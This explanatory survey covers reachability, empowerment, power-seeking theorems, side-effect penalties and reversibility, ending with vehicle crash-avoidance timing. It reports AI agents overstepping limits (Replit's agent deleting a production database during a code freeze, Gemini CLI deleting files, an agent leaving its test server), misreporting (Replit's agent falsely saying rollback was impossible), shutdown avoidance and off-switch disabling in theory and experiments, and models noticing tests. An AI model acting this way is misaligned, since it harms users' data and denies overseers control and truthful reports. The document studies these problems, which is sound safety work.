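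In the car example, the true danger zone in front of the lorry is 25 metres deep for a driver who can only brake. If the computer estimates 30 metres, the driver brakes a little early, but if it estimates 20, a driver 22 metres away feels safe and hits the lorry. The errors have the opposite effects for swerving. Changing lanes takes about 0.9 seconds, or 18 metres of road, so any car further away than that can escape. If the computer wrongly includes cars 16 metres away in the escape set, a driver at 17 metres will trust a manoeuvre that cannot succeed.

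Even the cautious error becomes dangerous if a car uses the hazard set to decide when to stop trying to avoid a crash. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) describes two mistakes. A car may wrongly judge a crash unavoidable and brace for impact while it can still escape, or it may miss the point at which escape becomes impossible and lose time it needed to make the crash less severe. The paper connects these mistakes to a 2021 German law, which requires automated vehicles to have an accident-prevention system and gives human life the highest priority when some damage is unavoidable. Applying such a rule requires deciding whether the damage was unavoidable.

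An overestimate of the danger zone is useful for deciding when to brake, but not for deciding when to give up on finding a way out. A car that makes both decisions needs two estimates of the zone, one too large and one too small. When the car is inside the larger estimate but outside the smaller one, it should keep looking for a way out.

Either estimate used to be hard to compute for large systems. In 2007 Mitchell could find no demonstration of grid-based methods much beyond four dimensions, although some forward methods already handled hundreds. Wetzlinger and Althoff avoid the grid by moving whole geometric shapes through time, and they analyse systems with well over a hundred state variables. Their method works only for linear systems, so it can't analyse a skidding car, whose motion is nonlinear.

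### Measuring reach in bits

Comparing the sizes of two reachable sets requires a number. Traffic researchers can measure an area, such as the *drivable area* that a car can reach without a collision. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a number that would work for any agent, from a bacterium to a chess player. They were partly inspired by the board game Othello, in which players improved greatly once they paid attention to mobility, the number of moves open to them.

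Counting moves has an obvious flaw, since several moves may lead to the same result and one move may lead to several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as messages and its later sensor readings as what arrives at the other end. *Empowerment* is the capacity of that channel, the most information about the actions that the sensors could pick up $n$ steps later:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \; I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

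$A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the later reading. $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action sequence. If each sequence has only one possible result and the agent can tell the results apart, the best distribution makes every reachable state equally likely. Empowerment is then $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of distinct reachable states.

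An agent on a square grid can move one cell north, south, east or west at each step, or stay where it is. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many of them end in the same cell as another sequence.

| Position | Cells reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Trapped on all sides | 1 | 0 bits |

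Adding a second button that also means "north" changes nothing in this table. That is a clear improvement on counting actions, which treats "brake at 99%" as a new option. Empowerment also accounts for reliability. An agent that can step left or right has 1 bit of empowerment. This falls to 0.53 bits if the floor is slippery and each step goes the wrong way one time in ten, and to zero if the direction is pure chance, although both cells remain reachable in all three cases. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, describes empowerment as an agent's reliable and perceptible influence on the world.

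The word "perceptible" is a problem if the measure is used for safety, because by this definition a machine that leaks a gas it cannot detect has no influence over the gas. The measure also doesn't account for whether the states are good or bad. If 12 of the 13 cells on open ground contain mines, the agent still scores 3.70 bits, more than it would in a corner with six harmless cells. A modeller can lower the score by merging all 12 explosions into one state called "destroyed", which leaves two distinguishable results and 1 bit. But the lower score then comes from how the modeller chose to describe the minefield, and that choice depended on already knowing that explosions are bad.

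### States, strategies and unknown goals

The phrase "reachable states in policy space" can describe the states that an agent could reach under some allowed strategy. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by recording, for each strategy, the share of its time the agent would spend in each state, with more weight on the near future. Together these records form a region, which is a single point for the trapped agent and large for an agent that can reach and stay in many cells.

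The same phrase might also refer to the strategies that can be reached from the present one by permitted changes. In the example where $x$ doubles at every step, there were 27 rules for the states −1, 0 and 1. Suppose that the present rule is never to push, and the operator has time to change the action for only one state. Seven rules can then be reached, including the present one, and only one of them keeps the system viable from $x = 1$. If regulations allow changes only to the action at 0, no reachable rule keeps it viable from there. In both cases $x = 1$ is still in the viability kernel, because a suitable rule exists among the 27. Similarly, a hospital may have empty wards that it has no authority to open.

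Ji and colleagues also tested the old hope that an agent with high empowerment is well placed for whatever task comes next, and they proved a version of it. If the number of states is finite and the unknown goal is equally likely to point in any direction, empowerment guarantees the agent a minimum benefit from adapting to the goal once it is known. But if states vary continuously, an agent can have unlimited empowerment and gain almost nothing. For example, a dial with a million distinguishable settings gives an agent nearly 20 bits of empowerment, even if it changes a room's temperature by only a thousandth of a degree. And if some kinds of goal are more likely than others, high empowerment may bring no benefit at all.

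For safety, some states are much more desirable than others, such as a car being on the road rather than in the river. A large reachable set is therefore most useful for meeting needs that nobody can predict. It is much less useful against a known hazard, for which the backward tube is the better tool.

### When the options belong to an AI system

So far, the agent with the options has also been the one in danger, but a machine can have the options while the people around it are at risk. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its own options open.

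Their example is an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or switch between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can't stay in one of its states. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average success across many possible goals:

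$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

A goal here is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward that the agent can collect from $s$ onwards. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much future rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which doesn't depend on what the agent does, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For a patient agent, the left-hand room has a power of about 0.58.

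The theorem applies to any assignment of rewards, not just those drawn at random in this way, and concerns all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and shutting down leads to one end state while carrying on gives a choice of two. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be arranged in six ways, and four of them put the 3 in a state reached by carrying on. If carrying on gave a choice of 99 end states, the highest reward would be among them in 99% of arrangements. In general, if one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many shufflings favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

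The result doesn't require an optimal agent. In the example with three end states, an agent that always sought the lowest reward would also carry on in four cases out of six. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to decision-makers ranging from optimal to learned to random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that this supports fears of an AI takeover. One of his objections is that avoiding shutdown is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. Money would help most people achieve most of their goals, but few of them rob banks, because they have other goals too. Another objection is that a real agent acts on its one set of values, not on shuffled versions of them. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would lead it to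 keep running.

His neatest argument replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's count, most goals now favour going to Dreamland. In the example with three end states, replacing the shutdown state with 100 dream states would make 98% of the shufflings favour Dreamland. Either this is an easy cure for the danger, or any sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to begin with. The architect's three floor plans for one hospital raised the same problem.

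The objections show that the theorem can't forecast what a particular AI system will do, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible in practice. The theorem is still a warning to designers, who can't assume that a machine will allow itself to be switched off if its goal was chosen for other reasons. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds some truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power, and argues that it will predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

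### Watching an agent's reach grow

Researchers can measure how much influence a working AI agent has over its surroundings. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates the *effective* empowerment of agents that act through text, which is the influence an agent actually exerts. *Potential* empowerment is the most it could exert. Ji and colleagues compare effective empowerment to a hiker who walks down a chosen trail, and potential empowerment to one who stays on the summit with every trail available.

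The method uses records of what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw some steps later. Two neural networks, one for the earlier moment and one for the later, together score how well the later observation fits the earlier one, first without the action and then with it. The average difference between the scores estimates how many bits of information the action adds about the later observation. In small puzzles where Song and colleagues could also calculate the true values, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

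They then compared empowerment with success at tasks. On three of four groups of websites in a web-browsing test, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear correlation, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. When all the websites were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39. The measure also failed in a customer-service test where every model succeeded in 3% to 7% of tasks. Smaller models scored higher on empowerment there because they made up many different invalid commands and received many different error messages.

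The most interesting result for safety came when Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, but these estimates are approximate. Still, the score rose when the agent gained access, even though the estimator had been given no definition of a password.

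On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, an open model called Qwen did badly at its tasks but scored high on empowerment. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test server for external websites, including the real Reddit. The score was misleading as a measure of competence, but it would have been useful as an alarm, because a supervisor wants to know when an agent leaves its test environment.

### Raising a person's reach instead

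If a machine's options can be a hazard, a designer can have the machine increase a person's options instead. Du and colleagues proposed this in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), and Ellis and colleagues applied it to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025).

An assistant that tries to increase the number of states its user can reach has the advantage of not needing to guess what she wants. Suppose a person on the grid is walled in on all four sides. If the assistant removes one wall to open a corridor, the number of cells she can reach in two steps rises from one to three, or from 0 to 1.58 bits. An assistant that guesses her destination and carries her there does better if it guesses right. If it guesses wrong and leaves her in another enclosed cell, she can still reach only one cell. But the calculation must count only the moves she can make, so a staircase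 adds no reachable states for someone in a wheelchair.

Some writers on internet forums go much further and want to make options the main goal of a powerful AI. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post by a user called jacob_cannell, proposes that such a system should empower other agents. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* collects objections from the discussion. A system might paralyse people now to preserve what they could do later. It might also forbid choices that reduce a person's options, such as going to live alone in the mountains. Most things that people value, including marriage and children, close off some alternatives, so a system that preserved every option would stop people from choosing them.

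According to a reply below that post, the proposal rests on the idea that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more control over the future. Empowerment therefore approximates what a person wants, but the approximation becomes perfect only as the discount factor approaches 1. The reply acknowledges that real people discount the future. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 per year, for example, gives a benefit 50 years away about 8% of the weight of one today. The reply also acknowledges that people care about one another, and that combining the empowerment of many people is an unsolved problem, since one person's gain in empowerment may reduce another's. It adds that agents with a discount factor of 1 would all have the same best plan, which is to take control of the universe. An assistant that assumes its user is such an agent has a poor model of her.

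*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* suggests a different goal, maximizing the long-term diversity of states in the universe. This would give an AI a reason to protect ecosystems and tolerate eccentric choices, because both produce variety. In a more self-interested version of the argument, an AI that can't foresee its own needs should keep people around because they create new possibilities. The AI would lose this reason to protect people if they ever closed off more possibilities than they created.

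Using diversity as a goal requires a measure of how different two states are, and the forum post gives only analogies, such as a cat being closer to a dog than to a chair. It also requires a way to exclude unwanted variety, since a thousand new diseases would make the world more diverse. A more modest design would penalise an AI for making states unreachable, as *relative reachability* does, without rewarding it for making new ones reachable.

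## How can the reversibility of a decision be scored?

Someone deletes a document from a shared drive that keeps deleted files for 30 days. How reversible this is depends on whether anyone can get the document back, how likely they are to succeed, what it would cost, and how long recovery remains possible. On day 29, a user can restore the document with two clicks. On day 31, a data recovery firm might offer a 60% chance of success for £2,000, provided nobody has used the disk in the meantime.

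Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, combine three of these considerations in the *degree of reversibility* of an action $a$ taken in a state $s$:

$$\phi_K(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\; P_\pi(\text{return to } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps} \mid s, a)$$

This is the highest probability of returning to $s$ within $K$ steps that any strategy $\pi$ can achieve. One of their examples comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game where a warehouse keeper can push boxes but not pull them. After one push against a wall, the keeper needs at least 17 moves to restore the original position, so the push is irreversible with $K = 10$ but fully reversible with $K = 20$. The definition leaves out cost, so a five-step return that bankrupts the owner scores the same as a free one.

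It also requires the exact old state. A full description of the world includes the date, so taken literally, no action would count as reversible. In practice, someone has to list the features that must match. The person who wrote a document may consider it restored once the text is back, but a lawyer may also need the file's original modification date.

### What an action puts out of reach

A penalty based only on whether the old state can return has an awkward consequence: after the first irreversible step, further damage is free. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a robot would pay the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative considers every state and measures how much harder the action has made it to get there. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

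$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ under strategy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the present state scores 1, a state one step away 0.9, a state two steps away 0.81, and an unreachable state 0. A single step that works nine times out of ten and otherwise fails for good also scores 0.81, so the number mixes delay with probability.

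The *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state $s'$:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a program overwrites an old text with a new one and keeps no copy of the old one. Four states matter, and the baseline is the state in which the program has done nothing.

| State | Reachability in the baseline | After overwriting | Loss |
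|---|---|---|---|
| Old text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New text | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Blank page | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| French translation of the old text | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The penalty is 1.81 divided by 4, or 0.4525. The new text is now easier to reach, but the formula counts gains as zero, so a program cannot offset what it destroys with what it creates. Empowerment allows such an offset, because an agent that loses one reachable state and gains another keeps the same score.

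If the program keeps a copy that it can restore in one step, then after the overwrite the old text scores 0.9, the translation scores 0.729, and the penalty drops to 0.045. If the copy has only a 50% chance of being readable, the penalty is 0.249.

The agent's total reward is its task reward minus the penalty multiplied by a factor $\beta$, which the designer chooses. Krakovna and colleagues want a robot to break eggs when someone asks for an omelette but to walk round a vase in its way. A suitable $\beta$ achieves both, because making the omelette earns much more reward than taking the shortcut through the vase.

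Relative reachability has the same problem as counting options. If the list also includes nine translations of the old text, the penalty for the same overwrite rises from 0.45 to 0.70. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. They acknowledge that the measure accounts for how long a return takes but not for its other downsides. They also acknowledge that the exact calculation is feasible only in tiny environments, because it covers every pair of states.

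### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can turn a sensible penalty into an incentive to do harm. The obvious choice is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. The agent had an unrelated task, but under a relative reachability penalty with this baseline, it took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

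An *inaction* baseline removes this incentive by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The baseline causes a different problem when the belt carries a vase and the agent is rewarded for saving it before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after receiving the reward, the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. In several versions of the experiment, the agent put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

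The *stepwise inaction* baseline leaves out only the agent's latest action. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it later. This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. When an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent avoids the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with and without the latest action, assuming the agent does nothing afterward, and compare the two. The score then also reflects deadlines. Overwriting a text whose only other copy expires tonight brings a larger penalty than overwriting one with a permanent copy, because the text is lost for most of the simulated future.

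Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline passed both conveyor belt tests. It also passed a third test, in which the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. Every version of the simpler all-or-nothing penalty failed that third test. All three tests used small grid worlds, and the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

Doing nothing can be a poor baseline, though. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. An agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" is a better baseline, but somebody has to define its equivalent for every task.

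In another experiment, the agent could disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if the penalty covered only losses of reachability, but not if it also covered gains. Penalising gains also discourages useful changes, which may be acceptable if it keeps the off switch working.

### Keeping other goals attainable

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

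$$R_{\text{total}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,\varnothing) - Q_i(s,a)\big|$$

The first term is the reward for the task. The sum runs over $n$ auxiliary goals, which nobody has asked the agent to pursue. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of goal $i$ the agent could obtain by taking action $a$ and then pursuing that goal, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. If an auxiliary goal is worth 10 after doing nothing and 4 after the action, the penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if the action raises the value to 16, because the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

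The designers of a factory robot may fail to specify everything they want from it. But a broken conveyor belt would hinder almost any goal they could have, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) had introduced a harder test for these methods, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues then tested an agent in the game using a single auxiliary goal. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the goal. The agent's main task was to build or remove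 certain patterns. Its reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, compared with the same learning method without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
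| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The last row matters most because new cells appear at random in that task. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state limited side effects well in the other three tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it. In the last task, agents with that penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

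The results also depended on $\lambda$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving, which is the easiest way to have no effect. The main experiments tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects increased but stayed below those of the unpenalised agent. Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary goal suffices because destroying patterns reduces the value of many goals at once. Such a goal gives no protection against harm that does not affect it.

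### Learning from the order of events

Both penalties require an estimate of what the agent could still reach or achieve. Another method requires less computation and infers reversibility from the order of recorded events. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) compares a glass and a rubber ball that fall off a table. The glass is on the table before it is on the floor in every recording. The ball bounces back up, so in a random pair of moments it is as likely to be on the floor first as on the table first.

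Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network on shuffled pairs of observations to predict which came first. If the network is very confident about the order, they treat the change as irreversible. They also prove a link with the exact definition:

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_\pi(s,a)$$

The probability on the left is the chance, estimated from the records, that the old state comes after the result of the action. The probability on the right is the true chance that an agent behaving as it did in the records will return to the old state. If the old state comes second in only 1% of pairs, the agent's chance of returning is at most 2%.

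A different strategy might still find a way back, and the guarantee against that is much weaker. If the agent takes every available action with probability at least $\rho$, the records rule out a return within $K$ steps only when the estimate falls below $\rho^K/2$. For the box that takes 17 moves to put back, and an agent that chooses at random among four directions, that threshold is about 3 in 100 billion. The network's estimates in Sokoban were still very accurate, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain that accuracy.

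Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimates in two ways. The first was a filter that rejects any action that looks too hard to reverse and makes the agent choose again. They tested it on a cart that has to keep a pole balanced, after training the network on random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average. With the filter, an agent that chose its moves at random kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps, while two standard trained agents kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The cart can't raise a fallen pole, so the filter kept the system inside something close to its viability kernel, even though it had not been given a definition of failure.

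The alternative is to penalize irreversible actions without forbidding them. Only about 1% of moves in Sokoban are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that half the levels require at least one, for instance because a box belongs next to a wall. A strict filter would make those levels impossible to solve. An agent with the penalty solved nearly all of them. Baking a loaf is as irreversible as burning one, so the score must be combined with a separate judgement about which irreversible changes are worth making.

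The records can also be misleading. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the bedroom, the network may score that move as irreversible even if the agent could go back. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents that are still learning and whose behaviour stays partly random. Such random behaviour is reasonable in a game but not on a company's live database.

Later work has mostly changed how the estimate is used. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a classifier judges whether the agent is already in an irreversible state, so that the agent can ask for human help instead of wasting further attempts. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that comparing only nearby moments misses long routes back to an earlier state, and that a single confidence threshold works poorly in some situations. It replaces the trained network with a running estimate from the agent's own experience and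 adds an explicit rollback step. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) pairs reversible tasks with irreversible ones to isolate how much irreversibility itself harms learning.

### The price of committing too early

The designer of a penalty has to choose its size, $\beta$ or $\lambda$, largely by trial and error. Economists instead calculate a figure from what the decision-maker stands to learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, developed this idea in 1974 for choices such as building on a natural area.

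Suppose a council can flood a valley for a reservoir, which would earn £5 million in the first year. After that year, everyone will know how much the valley would have been worth, and the remaining result of having flooded it is either a gain of £10 million or a loss of £14 million, with equal probability. In millions, flooding now is worth

$$5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-14) = 3$$

This is positive, so a council that compared it only with leaving the valley alone for ever would go ahead. But if the council waits, it gives up the first £5 million and floods the valley only on good news:

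$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 5$$

Waiting is better by £2 million, even though the council cares only about averages and has no aversion to risk.

The *quasi-option value* is the part of the value of waiting that comes from being able to use the news. If the council waited but ignored the news, its best choice would be to leave the valley alone, which is worth 0, because flooding it in the second year would be worth −£2 million. Waiting and using the news is worth £5 million, so the quasi-option value is £5 million. This is easily confused with the £2 million advantage of waiting over flooding now, which also takes account of the lost first year.

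Suppose the council could drain the reservoir and restore the valley. If restoration always works and costs $c$ million, flooding now is worth $10 - c/2$, which beats waiting as long as $c$ is below 10. If restoration is free but works only with probability $q$, flooding now is worth $3 + 7q$, which beats waiting once $q$ exceeds about 29%. So even expensive or unreliable restoration can justify flooding now. But if the bad news arrives after the last date on which restoration is possible, the option adds nothing, and the value of flooding now falls back to 3.

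Waiting has so far been safe because the council could still build the reservoir a year later. If there is a 40% chance that the opportunity disappears in the meantime, waiting is worth only 3, no more than flooding now. Delay can also cause irreversible damage. The driver 40 metres from the lorry has 0.75 seconds left to brake, so can't spend a full second finding out whether the lorry is about to move. A government that waits for better climate science before closing a coal plant saves money but can't easily remove the carbon dioxide the plant emits while it waits. Closing the plant may be irreversible too, so advice to "keep options open" doesn't settle whether to wait. Flood planners handle such cases with adaptation pathways, which set out in advance when to switch from one measure to the next.

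The calculation needs a probability and a value for every outcome, and a council that has all of these can compare 5 with 3 directly. The quasi-option value is more useful as a reminder to include the option of waiting in the comparison.

### Agents that delete real files

When a software agent waits, it is usually because it has stopped to ask a person. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes destructive side effects, such as deleting files while pursuing a legitimate goal, from irreversible actions without confirmation, such as making a payment or publishing something before a person has checked it.

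In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was using it to build an application. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to Lemkin's posts, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that he got his data back. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes.

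The agent had overestimated the damage. A user who believed it might have started again from scratch and let the recoverable versions expire. The opposite error, confidently promising a backup that doesn't exist, would be worse. A test restore is much better evidence of what can be recovered than the agent's own account.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Other companies' agents have caused similar accidents. A few days after Lemkin's posts, Vanlightly came across a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted Anurag Gupta's files while he was trying it out.

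An ordinary request such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that permanently delete data, as OpenAI notes in the system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. It therefore trained the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits in place.

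Rates of destructive behaviour have fallen in some tests since then. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the subject, which includes one test that uses a simulated system and another that replays parts of earlier coding sessions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the findings, reports that Mythos Preview had a failure rate of 0.8% on the test of destructive actions in production systems, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In June, Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

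The trend has not been steady. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) discusses users' reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files it should not have touched. By his account, OpenAI's simulations found destructive behaviour in 0.019% of the model's tasks, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 190 incidents. Vaughan adds that in every reported case the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a program can change.

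OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with its successor on simulated office work. The situations were deliberately tricky but always had a safe solution. Each model worked with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user.

| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
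| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Destructive actions had the lowest rates and are also the easiest to recover from. A backup can restore deleted data and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but a leak can't be undone once someone has read the file. Asking for confirmation greatly reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions but did not reduce Astra's leaks, perhaps because an agent asks only when it recognises that an action is consequential. A score based only on destructive actions would not show this difference.

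By Kalra and Paddock's formula, zero failures in 1,000 tasks rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. In a larger comparison, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Serious misbehaviour here includes disabling monitoring as well as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

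The other approach is to change the tools so that mistakes do less damage. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software, lets a tool's author label it as read-only or destructive, among other things. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which evaluates agents by the effects of their tool calls, cites these labels alongside Atomix, a system for transactional tool use. Databases have used transactions for decades. Changes stay provisional until the program commits them, and if something goes wrong before then, the database discards them all. When an agent's tools work this way, somebody can still reject a deletion before it takes effect.

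A fixed label can't capture how reversible an action is, because that depends on the circumstances. Deleting a table is a nuisance if last night's backup works, but a disaster if the agent deleted the backups an hour earlier. Rolling back a transaction can't recall an email that has already been sent. Mail programs that offer to "undo" a message usually hold it for a few seconds before sending it, and the sender can cancel it only during that time.

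## How much time and room does a vehicle have left to avoid a crash?

Nobody can undo a collision, so vehicle engineers concentrate on the seconds before one. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead has a time-to-collision (TTC) of 2.5 seconds, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. The driver has less time than that to act, because braking and steering also take time.

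### The last moment to act

If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. It can travel another 25 metres before braking, so the last moment to brake is 1.25 seconds away. Suppose the car has to move over by 2 metres to steer past the obstacle. At a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this takes about 0.82 seconds, so the last moment to steer is about 1.68 seconds away. A real swerve takes somewhat longer, since the tyres need a moment to build up force and the driver then has to straighten the car.

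For a distance $d$, a speed $v$, braking $a_x$, sideways acceleration $a_y$ and a sideways shift $w$, the two times are

$$\text{time to brake} = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a_x}, \qquad \text{time to steer} = \frac{d}{v} - \sqrt{\frac{2w}{a_y}}$$

Both formulas subtract the time the manoeuvre takes from the TTC. Braking takes longer the faster the car is going, while the swerve takes 0.82 seconds at any speed. With these figures, the two times are equal at about 13 metres per second (47 km/h). Below that speed, a driver can still brake after it is too late to steer, and above it the reverse is true.

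The *time-to-react* (TTR) is the later of these two moments, here 1.68 seconds. Westhofen and colleagues give the general form:

$$\mathrm{TTR} = \max_{m \in M} \mathrm{TTM}(m)$$

$M$ is a list of manoeuvres. $\mathrm{TTM}(m)$, the time-to-manoeuvre, is the latest moment at which manoeuvre $m$ still avoids the collision, or minus infinity if $m$ can't avoid it. The list may include hard acceleration, which is useless against an obstacle ahead but can get a car clear of crossing traffic.

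| Situation | TTC | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | TTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, next lane free | 2.5 s | 1.25 s | 1.68 s | 1.68 s |
| Dry road, next lane full | 2.5 s | 1.25 s | none | 1.25 s |
| Wet road (half the grip), next lane free | 2.5 s | now | 1.35 s | 1.35 s |
| Wet road, next lane full | 2.5 s | now | none | 0 s |

The TTC is the same in every row because its formula contains only distance and speed. The driver in the last row has to brake fully at once, yet has the same TTC as a driver who could wait more than a second and a half.

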